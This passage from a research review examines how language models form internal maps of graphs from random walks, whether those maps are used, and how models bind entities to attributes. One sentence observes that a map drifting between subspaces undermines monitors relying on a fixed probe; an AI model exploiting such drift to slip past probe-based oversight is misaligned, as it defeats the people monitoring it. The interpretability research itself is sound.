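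| New vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| B | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| C | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| D | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |

A and B differ by ½ in all four columns, so their squared distance is now 1, as it is for every other edge. A and C differ by 1 in two columns, so their squared distance is still 2. The energy is 4/8, or 0.5, the lowest value the ring allows. The four points are the corners of a square, in the order of the ring. The calculation involved no inference about the graph. Apart from scale, it is one round of the averaging in Yang and colleagues' theory, with equal weight on the word and its neighbours.

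Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which are nearly perpendicular. In a PCA plot, they formed a shapeless cloud before the mixing step and a clear four-by-four grid after it. With exactly perpendicular vectors, one mixing step lowers the grid's normalised energy from 0.20 to 0.11. The minimum is about 0.04, so one step gives a recognisable grid but not the smoothest layout.

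The real activations also look like mixtures of the current word and the one before it. Arditi plotted the last 200 positions of a walk individually instead of averaging them by word. The points for "math" tended to lie between the centre for "math" and the centre for the preceding word, which was "plane" in some cases and "egg" in others.

Mixing can also explain the ring that Park and colleagues found when they used random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The first word of each pair doesn't follow a neighbour, so only half of the occurrences pick up information about a neighbour. The other half add, on average, the same vector to every word, which doesn't change the layout. On the four-word ring, the energy would still fall to 0.56.

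### Why the grid appears late

Arditi concedes that the mixing model is a large simplification. A real head multiplies the previous word's vector by matrices that keep only a small part of it, so a single head can't add the vector unchanged. Llama also has many heads and MLPs that repeatedly transform the activations. The experiments cover only the four-by-four grid, where copying is enough to solve the task.

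The timing is a more serious problem. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so mixing alone should produce the grid early, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. Park and colleagues averaged over the last 50 words however long the text was, so averaging over more occurrences can't explain the delay, and something else has to build up with context.

Arditi suggests that Yang and colleagues may have the fuller explanation. In their theory, attention mixes in neighbours from the whole text, and the vector for a word at position *k* lies within a distance proportional to 1/√*k* of a fixed vector for that word. This maximum distance shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 words. But induction heads do roughly this kind of mixing, and the grid still appeared without the top 32 of them. The remaining heads may do enough of the mixing, or the delay may have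 another cause.

### Deleting the map's directions

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the map itself instead of the heads. Ransome took the two main directions of the PCA plot for each of ten walks on the same grid, and found three directions that captured 93.3% of the variation among them. Deleting these three directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions gave 89.7%.

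Ransome also deleted the three directions after removing the top 32 previous-token heads, which Ransome calls copy heads. Removing the heads alone left accuracy at 28%, and deleting the directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model, not just a by-product.

The four-word ring shows why this doesn't follow. After mixing, all the differences between A, B, C and D lie in the plane of the square. Deleting that plane would leave four identical vectors, so even a model that only copies would fail, because nothing would distinguish the words. Three directions hold only part of the differences between 16 words, so deleting them should cause a partial drop. Three random directions out of 4,096 hold almost none of those differences, so the control is too easy to pass. A better control would delete directions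 that separate the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

Another of Ransome's results favours mixing. The map lay in nearly the same plane in every repeat when the words kept their places on the grid, but the planes were barely aligned when the same words were in new places. Mixing would produce this, because the directions of the map depend on which neighbours' vectors the heads add to each word's vector.

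### Comparing accuracy with copying

The formula that Park and colleagues used to reject perfect copying treats the words as independent draws, but a walk often returns to words it has just visited. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* calculates its reference curves from the walks themselves. For grids of 9 and 16 common nouns, the curves show how often the current word has already been followed by another word in the text at least once, or at least twice.

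These curves show when copying becomes possible, but they are not upper limits on accuracy. When a walk reaches a word for the first time, the previous word is always a legal next step, so a model can beat the curve by predicting that word. A model that copies imperfectly can fall below the curve. Accuracy above or below the curve is therefore weak evidence for or against copying.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues try to learn more from the accuracy curves by fitting a belief-dynamics model. The idea comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a language model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, with log odds of

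*b* + γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup> + *am*

where *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, *b* is the initial log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The last term is the effect of a steering vector of size *m*. Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the probability of the hypothesis is 5% after 25 examples, 50% after 100 and 95% after 225. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds moves the halfway point from 100 examples to 25.

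Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on prompts in which up to 128 example answers showed a persona, such as a psychopathic one. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, although the pattern broke down under very strong steering. Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that belief updating and induction circuits both contribute. But the "dual nature" in the paper's title refers to prompting and steering. The experiments don't isolate induction circuits, and an S-shaped curve gives little evidence about which mechanism produced it.

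In the version for graphs, the initial log odds depend on how long a description the graph needs:

*b* = *b*<sub>0</sub> − λ × (number of edges) × 4 bits

The four-by-four grid has 24 edges and needs 96 bits to describe, while a ring of 16 words needs 64. The fitted λ was positive, so the grid started with lower odds than the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as a sign of inference, since induction heads should treat all graphs alike and give a λ near zero.

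With only two graphs, however, λ is the difference between their starting odds, divided by 32 bits, so any other difference between the graphs would also affect it. Copying could well produce such a difference. The ring has 32 possible steps, counting both directions, and the grid has 48, so each step appears 1.5 times as often on the ring in a text of the same length. A model that needs several repetitions before it copies reliably would learn the ring sooner.

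### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues used mixed texts that switched between the grid and the ring in segments of 100 words. The grid's tipping point came later when more of the text was from the ring. They say copying can't explain this, but a text with a larger share from the ring also contains fewer grid steps to copy.

They also argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two shapes, not the separate, perpendicular ones in their PCA plots. But mixing alone can produce two separate shapes. Take seven words with perpendicular starting vectors and two rings:

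```
first ring     A B C D E F G  (back to A)
second ring    A C E G B D F  (back to A)
```

If both rings are equally common in the text, each word's vector gains the mean vector of its four neighbours, two from each ring. PCA then gives three planes.

| Principal components | Layout | Size compared with before mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First ring | 1.20 |
| 3 and 4 | Second ring | 0.86 |
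| 5 and 6 | Neither ring | 0.44 |

Both rings appear as perfect seven-sided figures in separate planes. This example is unusually tidy. A grid and a ring with randomly placed words would overlap somewhat. But principal components are always perpendicular, so finding the shapes in perpendicular planes is not by itself evidence of inference. As a next step, Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose measuring how well the subspaces match each graph's smooth patterns.

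Their energy figures don't support inference either. The ring's energy shows no clear fall. It rises from 0.785 to 0.828, though the rise is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.076 on the second figure. On their scale, which differs from the one used above, a 16-word ring scores about 1.07 if the layout ignores the graph and 0.08 at best. One round of mixing on perpendicular vectors would give 0.40. Llama's activations follow the ring much less closely than that, presumably because they also contain a lot that is unrelated to the graph.

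### Patching and steering the graph

In their causal experiments, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used pairs of 1,400-word texts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended with the same word. They ran the model on one text and replaced the residual stream at the last word with the one from the other text, the donor. They then compared the average score of the word's neighbours on the grid with that of its neighbours on the ring. A result of 0 means the model's preference didn't change, and 1 means it switched fully to that of the donor text.

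| Layer patched | Change in preference | Score advantage of neighbours missing from the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

The values near 1 in late layers are almost guaranteed, because the patch replaces the vector from which Llama computes its prediction. Copying, rather than inference, could explain the last column, where the patch raised the scores of neighbours whose edges the receiving text had never crossed. The donor text was a long walk on the graph that contains those edges, and it would typically have crossed each of them dozens of times. By the late layers, induction heads could already have copied these neighbours into the vector.

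To steer the model, they subtracted the average activation in ring texts from the average in grid texts and added the result to the activations in new ring texts. At the strongest setting, this recovered 0.45 of the difference in preference between the two kinds of text. Random vectors of the same size recovered 0.02, and vectors computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.01. So a specific direction distinguishes the two kinds of text and affects the prediction, and simple copying doesn't obviously require such a direction.

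It is less clear that steering makes the model follow the grid, because the measure also rises if the model only stops preferring the ring's neighbours. If its preferences in the two kinds of text are about equally strong, losing the ring preference completely would count as 0.5, slightly more than the steering achieved. The scores of grid neighbours whose edges were missing from the ring text were also hard to change.

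Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction circuits and inference about the graph work in parallel. They may be right, but so far the evidence for copying by induction circuits is much stronger than the evidence for inference.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would use an edge that the model has never seen in any text, including a donor text. For example, a walk on the following grid could avoid every step between "car" and "bird":

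```
apple --- rock --- sun ----- milk
  |        |        |         |
phone --- car      bird ---- opera
  |        |        |         |
sand ---- egg ---- math ---- box
  |        |        |         |
plane --- code --- mango --- house
```

Repeating earlier successors gives a model no basis for predicting "bird" after "car", but a model that uses the regularity of the grid might predict it to fill the missing link. "Mango" is a good comparison because, like "bird", it is three steps from "car" by two routes and has three neighbours in the text, so the walk visits both words equally often. A three-step random walk from "car" ends at "bird" 5.8% of the time and at "mango" 4.9%, so mixing favours "bird" only slightly. A much larger preference for "bird", over many random placements of the words, would be strong evidence that the model uses the grid's regularity. Removing the induction heads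 would then show whether that preference depends on them.

Because the words are unrelated, the model can't use their meanings to guess, as it could in Hosseini and colleagues' test. A negative result would be less informative than a positive one. The text shouldn't be too long, because if the walk visits "car" many times and never moves to "bird" next, the model may reasonably infer that there is no edge between them.

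Another test uses texts that switch between two graphs. Just after a switch from the grid to the ring, the walk reaches a word that it hasn't visited since the switch. A model that copies all earlier successors of that word would predict its neighbours in both graphs, while a model that tracks the current graph would predict only its neighbours on the ring. The step onto that word should follow an edge that both graphs share. Otherwise, a circuit that matches the last two words could copy the right successors from earlier walks on the ring.

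*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* applies similar logic to tasks whose rules reverse without warning. A correct response to an item that hasn't come up since the reversal counts as inference, because the model can't have learned it from feedback on that item. Larger models showed such inference in more of their sessions, so a failure by Llama-3.1-8B on either graph test wouldn't rule out inference in larger models.

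## The view that the structure is present but unused

A model that continues a random walk well might only be copying earlier steps. A new question about the same graph is a better test of whether it can use a map. If a model has inferred from a walk how 16 words lie on a grid, it should be able to name the word two steps below "bird". Lepori and colleagues found that open-weight language models mostly fail at such questions, even when their activations reflect the grid.

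A representation is called *deployable* in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and *inert* if it doesn't. The same map can therefore be deployable in one prompt and inert in another. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if the model can also use it outside the context that produced it, for example in a new task.

### The same walk in two places

Lepori and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The input was either walks on grids of 16 or 25 words or random pairs of neighbours from lines of 16 or 25 words. The researchers measured normalised Dirichlet energy and how well the distances between word vectors correlate with the number of steps between the words on the graph.

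The first experiment put the same text in two places. In one version, the text began the model's own reply, so the next word continued it. In the other, it was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, and several formatting tokens separated the end of the walk from the answer. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

Over 1,000 random placements of the words, the models performed well in the first version and poorly in the second. Yet both measures showed the graph about equally clearly in the two versions, if anything slightly more clearly in the user's message. Extending the text to 1,500 words didn't help.

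A model can therefore represent the map well and still answer badly. But the copying account also implies this failure, because the current token in the second version is a formatting marker, and an induction head has nothing useful to match until the model retrieves the last word of the walk. Even so, of four commercial models from 2025, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the next word well.

### Two steps down

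The second experiment used a task that Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of an unstated rule and asks the model to apply it to a new word. On the grid that has "apple" in one corner and "house" in the opposite one, the rule "two steps down" could look like this:

```
apple -> sand     rock  -> egg      sun -> math
milk  -> box      phone -> plane    car -> code

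bird  -> ?
```

The answer is "mango". The walk never puts "bird" directly before "mango", and the words are unrelated, so the model can't find the answer by copying a step or guessing from meaning. Other prompts used a rule of one step down or, on the larger grid, two steps down and one across.

All four models did poorly. Their best results were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk gives 33.3% on the grid and just over 50% on the lines. For the two-step rule, the six examples above use 12 of the 16 words, and "bird" is the thirteenth. A model that picks at random from the three unused words, "opera", "mango" and "house", is right a third of the time. Neither score is much evidence that the models used the grid.

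To check whether the models could learn the rule at all, Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt. Some models then scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the examples were clear enough. But the coordinates also turn the task into arithmetic on numbers in the text, so the control doesn't show how well a model would do if it had to read a perfect map from its own activations.

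They also compared each word's vectors in the walk and in the examples. The geometry was weaker in the examples, and they take this as a sign that the models don't carry the map over to the new task. Simple mixing would also make the geometry weaker there, because a neighbour comes before each word in the walk but not in the examples. Each word also appears only once or twice in the examples, so its average vector is noisier.

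### Decodable but not causal

"Inert" means that the map has no causal effect on the model's answers, but these experiments show only that the map is visible and the answers are poor. A model might use the map but apply the rule incorrectly. Editing the activations would help distinguish this case from one where the model doesn't use the map.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes such edits for a different in-context task. The text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process with a hidden state that changes at random and determines which symbols are likely. Predicting the text well requires a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. A probe could recover this belief from OLMo-2-1B, but patching did not change the model's predictions to match, even when it replaced the full residual stream. This model also did the task poorly. Across the settings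 studied, predictions were more accurate where the representations had a larger causal effect.

The multimodal model Emu3 shows an even wider gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Emu3's activations identified whether a set of route instructions ended ahead of or behind the start with 90.4% accuracy, against 67% for always giving the more common answer. Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the same items correctly, though the question may require more than the one coarse fact the probe reads. In the same paper, the activation directions that had a causal effect on the answers were mostly poor readouts of position, so deleting the direction most useful to a probe may miss what the model uses.

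The opposite case also occurs, where a model uses a representation that probes read poorly. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes explained at most 40% of the variation in spatial variables, but patching the middle layers reliably moved the models' answers towards those for a different route.

### Models that write out their reasoning

A model can also write the structure down instead of relying on its activations. Lepori and colleagues gave the two-part task to four 2025 reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on the lines, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The lines are easier because a model can chain the listed pairs in writing, and at most two words lie exactly two steps from a given word.

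Both Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the errors didn't come from the rule. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually named a grid of the right size, but the marking didn't check whether they knew where the words were on it. Telling the models the size of the grid raised their scores, but they still made mistakes.

Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash often raised it. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then has to rely on its internal map instead of faulty written reasoning.

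### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues raised accuracy without written reasoning by placing up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, examples of a two-step move and the correct answer. The words were names of fruit, and every demonstration arranged them differently, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to another.

In nine models from seven families, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. It also rose when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had seen little benefit from a smaller version, with three walks and three examples after each. In their version, the words kept the same places throughout.

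The demonstrations did not make the map clearer to the researchers' distance-based probe. (For a four-by-four grid that wraps around at the edges, its four coordinates can be a sine and a cosine for each circular direction. Neighbours then have a squared distance of 2 and all other pairs at least 4, so one cut-off separates them.)

In layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, on the ordinary four-by-four grid, the probe ranked a true edge above a non-edge 78% of the time without demonstrations and 76% with 16. The map was therefore better than chance (50%) but imperfect in both cases. Adding the demonstrations also hardly changed the normalised energy or the relative positions of the words.

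### A map that moves

What did change was the location of the map in the model's activations. Matsutani and colleagues trained separate probes for different numbers of demonstrations and compared the planes that these probes read. Their measure of overlap is

tr(Π Π′) / *r*

where Π and Π′ project onto the two subspaces and *r* is the number of dimensions. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives averages over five training runs for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid.

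| Layer | Overlap, 0 and 16 demonstrations | Overlap, 16 and 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

By the last layer, 16 demonstrations had turned the plane most of the way to perpendicular, and further demonstrations changed it little. The high values on the right suggest that the change isn't just noise from training the probes. A probe trained on prompts without demonstrations still worked on prompts with 16, but in layer 36 it scored 66%, compared with 74% for a probe trained on prompts with 16. This gap is a problem for any monitor that relies on a fixed probe.

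The centre of the map also moved, in a direction nearly perpendicular to its plane. This alone is weak evidence, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a given plane. Matsutani and colleagues therefore rely on the overlap and on the probes that lose accuracy. They suggest that the map moves to a place where later computations can read it more easily.

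### What erasing the map does

To test this, they erased the map from the words of the final walk and compared the damage with that from erasing random subspaces. The table gives the drop in the log probability of the correct answer, averaged over three Qwen3 models and five graphs. A drop of 0.08 makes the answer about 8% less likely.

| Subspace | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
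| Map | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.176 | 0.062 |

With demonstrations, the harm from erasing the map increased relative to the harm from random erasure in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations make the model use the map more. But on average, erasing the map did almost the same harm with demonstrations as without them. The relative increase arose because random erasure did much less harm with demonstrations.

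They reason that random erasure measures general fragility, which has to be subtracted. If so, erasing an unused map should do about as much harm as erasing a random subspace of the same size. Without demonstrations, erasing the map did only about half as much. A likely reason is that the random control pushes the activations in an unusual direction instead of deleting something that was there. A random plane contains very little of a word's vector, so the researchers scale that small part up to match the map before subtracting it.

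Much of the map survived the erasure, so the small drops don't prove that it is unimportant either. After 20 rounds of erasure with 16 demonstrations, a new probe in layer 20 still scored 68%, down from 76%.

Other measurements are consistent with greater use of the map. With more demonstrations, the representations of the words in the examples fitted the graph better, a fit that was weak in the earlier experiments. Attention at the point of answering also shifted from the examples towards the walk. Neither change shows what information the model uses from the walk.

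### How much is elimination?

Demonstrations can also teach a model to choose one of the three unused words. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of the final walk, which removes the information about neighbours. The Qwen3 models remained nearly as accurate, so most of their improvement didn't depend on the graph.

The researchers then measured how often a model picked one of the three remaining words, and how often those picks were correct. Both rates rose with more demonstrations. Accuracy on those picks exceeded the 33.3% expected from guessing, only modestly in Llama-3.2-3B but substantially in three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The commercial models ran with reasoning off or set to low, and GPT-6.1-Terra reached over 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk clearly reduced all three models' performance.

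Matsutani and colleagues accept that elimination accounts for a large part, but not all, of the gain. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the best sign that demonstrations help a model use the graph comes from the commercial models, while the erasure results come from the Qwen3 models, where elimination explains most of the improvement.

Demonstrations also helped on three less artificial tasks: ARC-AGI puzzles, where a model infers how one coloured grid turns into another; Mind2Web, where it chooses the next action on a website; and legal moves in Othello. The demonstrations came from other puzzles, websites and games. These gains are weak evidence about internal maps, because the researchers analysed activations only in the graph task and simple strategies can raise the scores. On ARC-AGI, they counted correct cells because the models solved few whole puzzles, and copying the input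 grid unchanged scores 51% on the first version and 57% on the second. In Othello, a random empty square is legal 41% of the time, compared with 16% for any random square, so a model could improve just by learning not to repeat a move.

### Geometry when inference succeeds

A representation may also be present but badly arranged for use. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* studies this with a task in which the model answers "left" or "right" to made-up words such as "baf". All the correct answers sometimes swap without warning, so the model can infer the rest from one mistake.

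Just before each new word appeared, a probe could identify the current set of answers about 90% of the time in sessions where the model showed no such inference, and about 93% of the time in sessions where it did. The 90% figure does not clearly show that the model had knowledge it didn't use, because the answers stayed the same for 15 to 32 trials at a time, and late in such a stretch they are obvious from the text. The trials that test inference come right after a swap, so an average over all trials is a poor measure of the probe's accuracy on them.

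The arrangement differed more between sessions with and without inference. After the word had appeared, a probe trained on some of the words identified the current answers for other words 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% of the time in sessions without it. The word itself could be decoded with about 99% accuracy in both.

To test whether this arrangement affects behaviour, the researchers trained models to keep the direction between the two sets of answers parallel across different responses and outcomes, without training them to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, compared with 76.1% after fine-tuning on text from the task. Applying the constraint only to the lower layers had little effect, while applying it to the upper layers raised accuracy on the first test of inference by about 21 points. So the arrangement probably affects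 behaviour. But the training sorts activations by the correct set of answers, which also gives the model information about the task, so the gain can't be credited to geometry alone.

### Mazes in text

Behavioural tests on mazes are harder to interpret because they don't distinguish a model that has no map from one that has a map but doesn't use it. Li, Zhu and colleagues asked four models a series of questions about distances in a maze, repeating the first question at the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from scratch, while Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes referred back to its earlier analysis. The researchers take the recalculation as a sign that models don't build up spatial knowledge, but the list of connections was still in the prompt, and searching it again is sensible even for a model that has a map. The researchers acknowledge that models may encode the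 maze internally and fail to use it consistently.

Adding solved examples to the prompt had mixed effects. On five-by-five mazes given as lists, three examples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 8% to 32% and DeepSeek-Chat from 14% to 48% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 0%. With step-by-step reasoning, examples sometimes lowered scores. For instance, DeepSeek-Chat fell from 68% to 44% on six-by-six mazes.

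Newer models do much better on some mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of 100 mazes given as images, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 30%. According to the paper's title, high accuracy doesn't imply visual planning. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), models had to explore a maze step by step, with only a history of their moves to work from. In a few runs on one of the harder sets, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. The mazes differ too much for a direct comparison, but it seems harder for a model to piece together a maze from its own moves than to search one it can see in full.

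### Representation or prompt?

"Inert" is best understood as describing how a model handles a map in a particular prompt. In the Qwen3 models, demonstrations raise accuracy while the map stays about as easy to decode, so a poor answer without them doesn't mean that the map was missing or could never affect an answer. But the demonstrations also move the map, so they don't simply activate an unchanged representation. It is uncertain how much the open models use the map even with demonstrations.

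A more direct test would take the example with "bird" and move that word's vector, within the plane of the map, to where "opera" lies. A model that uses the map should then answer "house" instead of "mango". Elimination couldn't explain that change, because both words are unused. If the edit worked with demonstrations and failed without them, that would show that the prompt determines whether the model uses its map.

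## Tables and changing facts: stored in a grid or fetched when asked

A model needs many steps of a random walk to infer its graph. But ordinary text often states facts outright and only once, such as that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, and a later sentence may change them. A model could keep a record of who lives where and update it after every sentence. Or it could leave the facts in the text and look one up when a question requires it.

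### Early evidence from beakers and text games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found early signs of an updated record. They used BART and T5, transformers with an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output. They fine-tuned both on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on transcripts of a text game with keys, doors and chests. They then trained a linear probe to recover the final state from the encoder's vectors.

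| | Beakers | Text game |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities correct, T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Single entities correct, untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Single entities correct, assuming nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Whole state correct, T5 | 14.3% | 53.8% |
| Whole state correct, assuming nothing changed | 0.0% | 9.7% |

The probe clearly found something that training had put there, but it seldom recovered the whole state of the beakers.

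Li, Nye and Andreas showed that the decoder uses these vectors by editing them. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker empty and the other with the second empty. They encoded the first text and replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. Neither text ended with both beakers empty, yet 75.4% of the instructions T5 then wrote made sense if both were empty. Without the replacement, the figures were 37.9% for one text and 29.1% for the other.

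For the beakers, the probe decoded the final contents from the vectors of the words that had described the initial contents. This is possible because the encoder's vector for an early word can include information from later text. Most current language models process text from left to right, so they can't update an early word's vector with later information.

### Matching labels for people and countries

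In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. A left-to-right model reading such a text first has to record which person goes with which country. Researchers call this binding.

They propose that the model adds matching labels, which they call binding IDs, to the two members of each pair:

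Alice: *f*(Alice) + *b*<sub>1</sub>  France: *g*(France) + *c*<sub>1</sub>

Bob: *f*(Bob) + *b*<sub>2</sub>  Thailand: *g*(Thailand) + *c*<sub>2</sub>

Here *f* and *g* give the vectors for the words themselves, and the *b* and *c* vectors depend only on the pair's number. To find Bob's city, the model looks for the country with label 2.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated *c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub> by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that matched the text, after correcting for its general preference for some answers.

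| Edit | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Both edits, with random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing, because two edits that merely damaged the activations would not cancel out.

The labels also carry over between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy on the capitals task was 88% with the task's own labels, 80% with labels from a task about fruit, and 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes. Labels from short biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, gave only 47%, compared with 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tried, but also a question-answering task that the model solves with a different mechanism.

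### First, second, third

The labels seem to mainly encode the order of the pairs. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B texts about seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They applied PCA to the vectors for the box names in the question and found a direction that followed the order of the boxes in the text. When they moved the vector for the first box one step along this direction, the model tended to name the second object. Two steps tended to give the third object, though the model sometimes skipped or repeated an object. The same edit to the vector for "Alice" should make the model answer with Bob's country.

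Dai and colleagues separated the order of the boxes from token position by putting filler words at the start of the text, which moved every token later but left the order unchanged. The direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with position. This fits an earlier test in which Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions assigned to the entities and attributes after the labels were already in place, with little effect on the answers.

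The direction also followed the order almost as well when the text only mentioned an apple in one place and a box in another. The model therefore seems to number items whether or not the text connects them, so a shared number indicates a connection only in texts that list things in matching pairs.

Prakash and colleagues traced how attention heads use this number, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit. Suppose the text is "Alice is in France. Bob is in Thailand" and the question is who is in Thailand. Heads at the first "Thailand" gather information about Bob's place in the order. Heads at "Thailand" in the question attend to the first mention and copy this information. Other heads pass it to the last token, where a final group retrieves the name for the first time by attending to "Bob" and raising its score.

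### Longer lists

Retrieval by order becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested it against two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. All three normally give the same answer, and two pairs don't offer enough different answers to tell them apart, so the example needs two more people:

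```
edited text   Alice-France   Bob-Thailand   Carol-Peru       Dan-Kenya
donor text    Bob-France     Alice-Peru     Carol-Thailand   Dan-Kenya
```

The edited text asks about Dan, and the donor text asks about Alice. Researchers can take the activation at the last token of the donor text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copy it into the edited text. If the activation contains "second pair", the model should answer "Thailand". If it contains "Alice", the answer should be "France". If it contains a pointer to "Peru", the answer should be "Peru".

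With 20 pairs or triples in the list, order determined Gemma 2 2B's answers for the first and last ones but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. The order signal was blurred there, and many answers came from neighbouring places in the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. A model combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the language model's next-word probabilities, and the same mixture appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

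The reflexive mechanism is necessary because the model processes text from left to right. To answer "Who lives in Thailand?", the model has to retrieve "Bob", but the vector at "Bob" can't contain "Thailand" because that word comes later. The model therefore has to find a pointer to "Bob" first and then follow it.

### A grid of people and relations

So far each person has had only one country. The order of the pairs is not enough if the text says that Alice was born in Japan and lives in France, and that Bob was born in Spain and lives in Thailand. The model also needs to keep the two relations apart:

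| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Alice | Japan | France |
| Entity 2: Bob | Spain | Thailand |

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct represents such texts in roughly this form. At layer 15, the vector for each attribute, such as "Thailand", contains the numbers of its entity and its relation. Two to five dimensions were enough to recover both numbers almost perfectly. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

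The attributes form a grid when plotted along the first two dimensions, but the plot adds little evidence beyond the probe's accuracy. The method used to choose these dimensions finds directions that predict the two numbers, so any model from which a linear probe can read both numbers would probably produce something like a grid.

Dai and colleagues asked questions of the form "Alice is to France as Bob is to what?" The question doesn't name the relation, so the model can't find the answer by matching a phrase in the text. They propose that the model takes the relation number from "France" and the entity number from "Bob", combines them at the last token into the address of a cell, and then looks for the attribute with that address.

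They tested each part of this account. For the question "Alice is to Japan as Bob is to what?", the answer is "Spain". Moving the vector for "Japan" in the question from relation 1 to relation 2 should change the answer to "Thailand". Edits like this lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one, as did edits to the entity number and to the last token. In another test, they moved an attribute's vector across the plane of the grid. The attribute's score was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Pushing the vectors in random directions had little effect, so general damage probably doesn't explain the results.

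### Position or meaning?

The numbers in the grid come from the order in which the text introduces people and relations, so the grid could just record position in the text. To test this, Dai and colleagues kept the first person's facts in place and shuffled the facts about the others. The text might then say that Bob lives in Thailand before saying that he was born in Spain, but "Spain" still lay near the column for birthplaces. A probe trained on the shuffled texts also worked fairly well on the original ones, and vice versa (*R*² was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit).

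The model therefore has to identify the second fact about Bob as the same kind of fact as the first about Alice. Repeated words could help, but in some of the texts one person "hails from" a city and another "was born in" one. Order seems to determine each column's number, and meaning helps determine which column a later fact belongs to.

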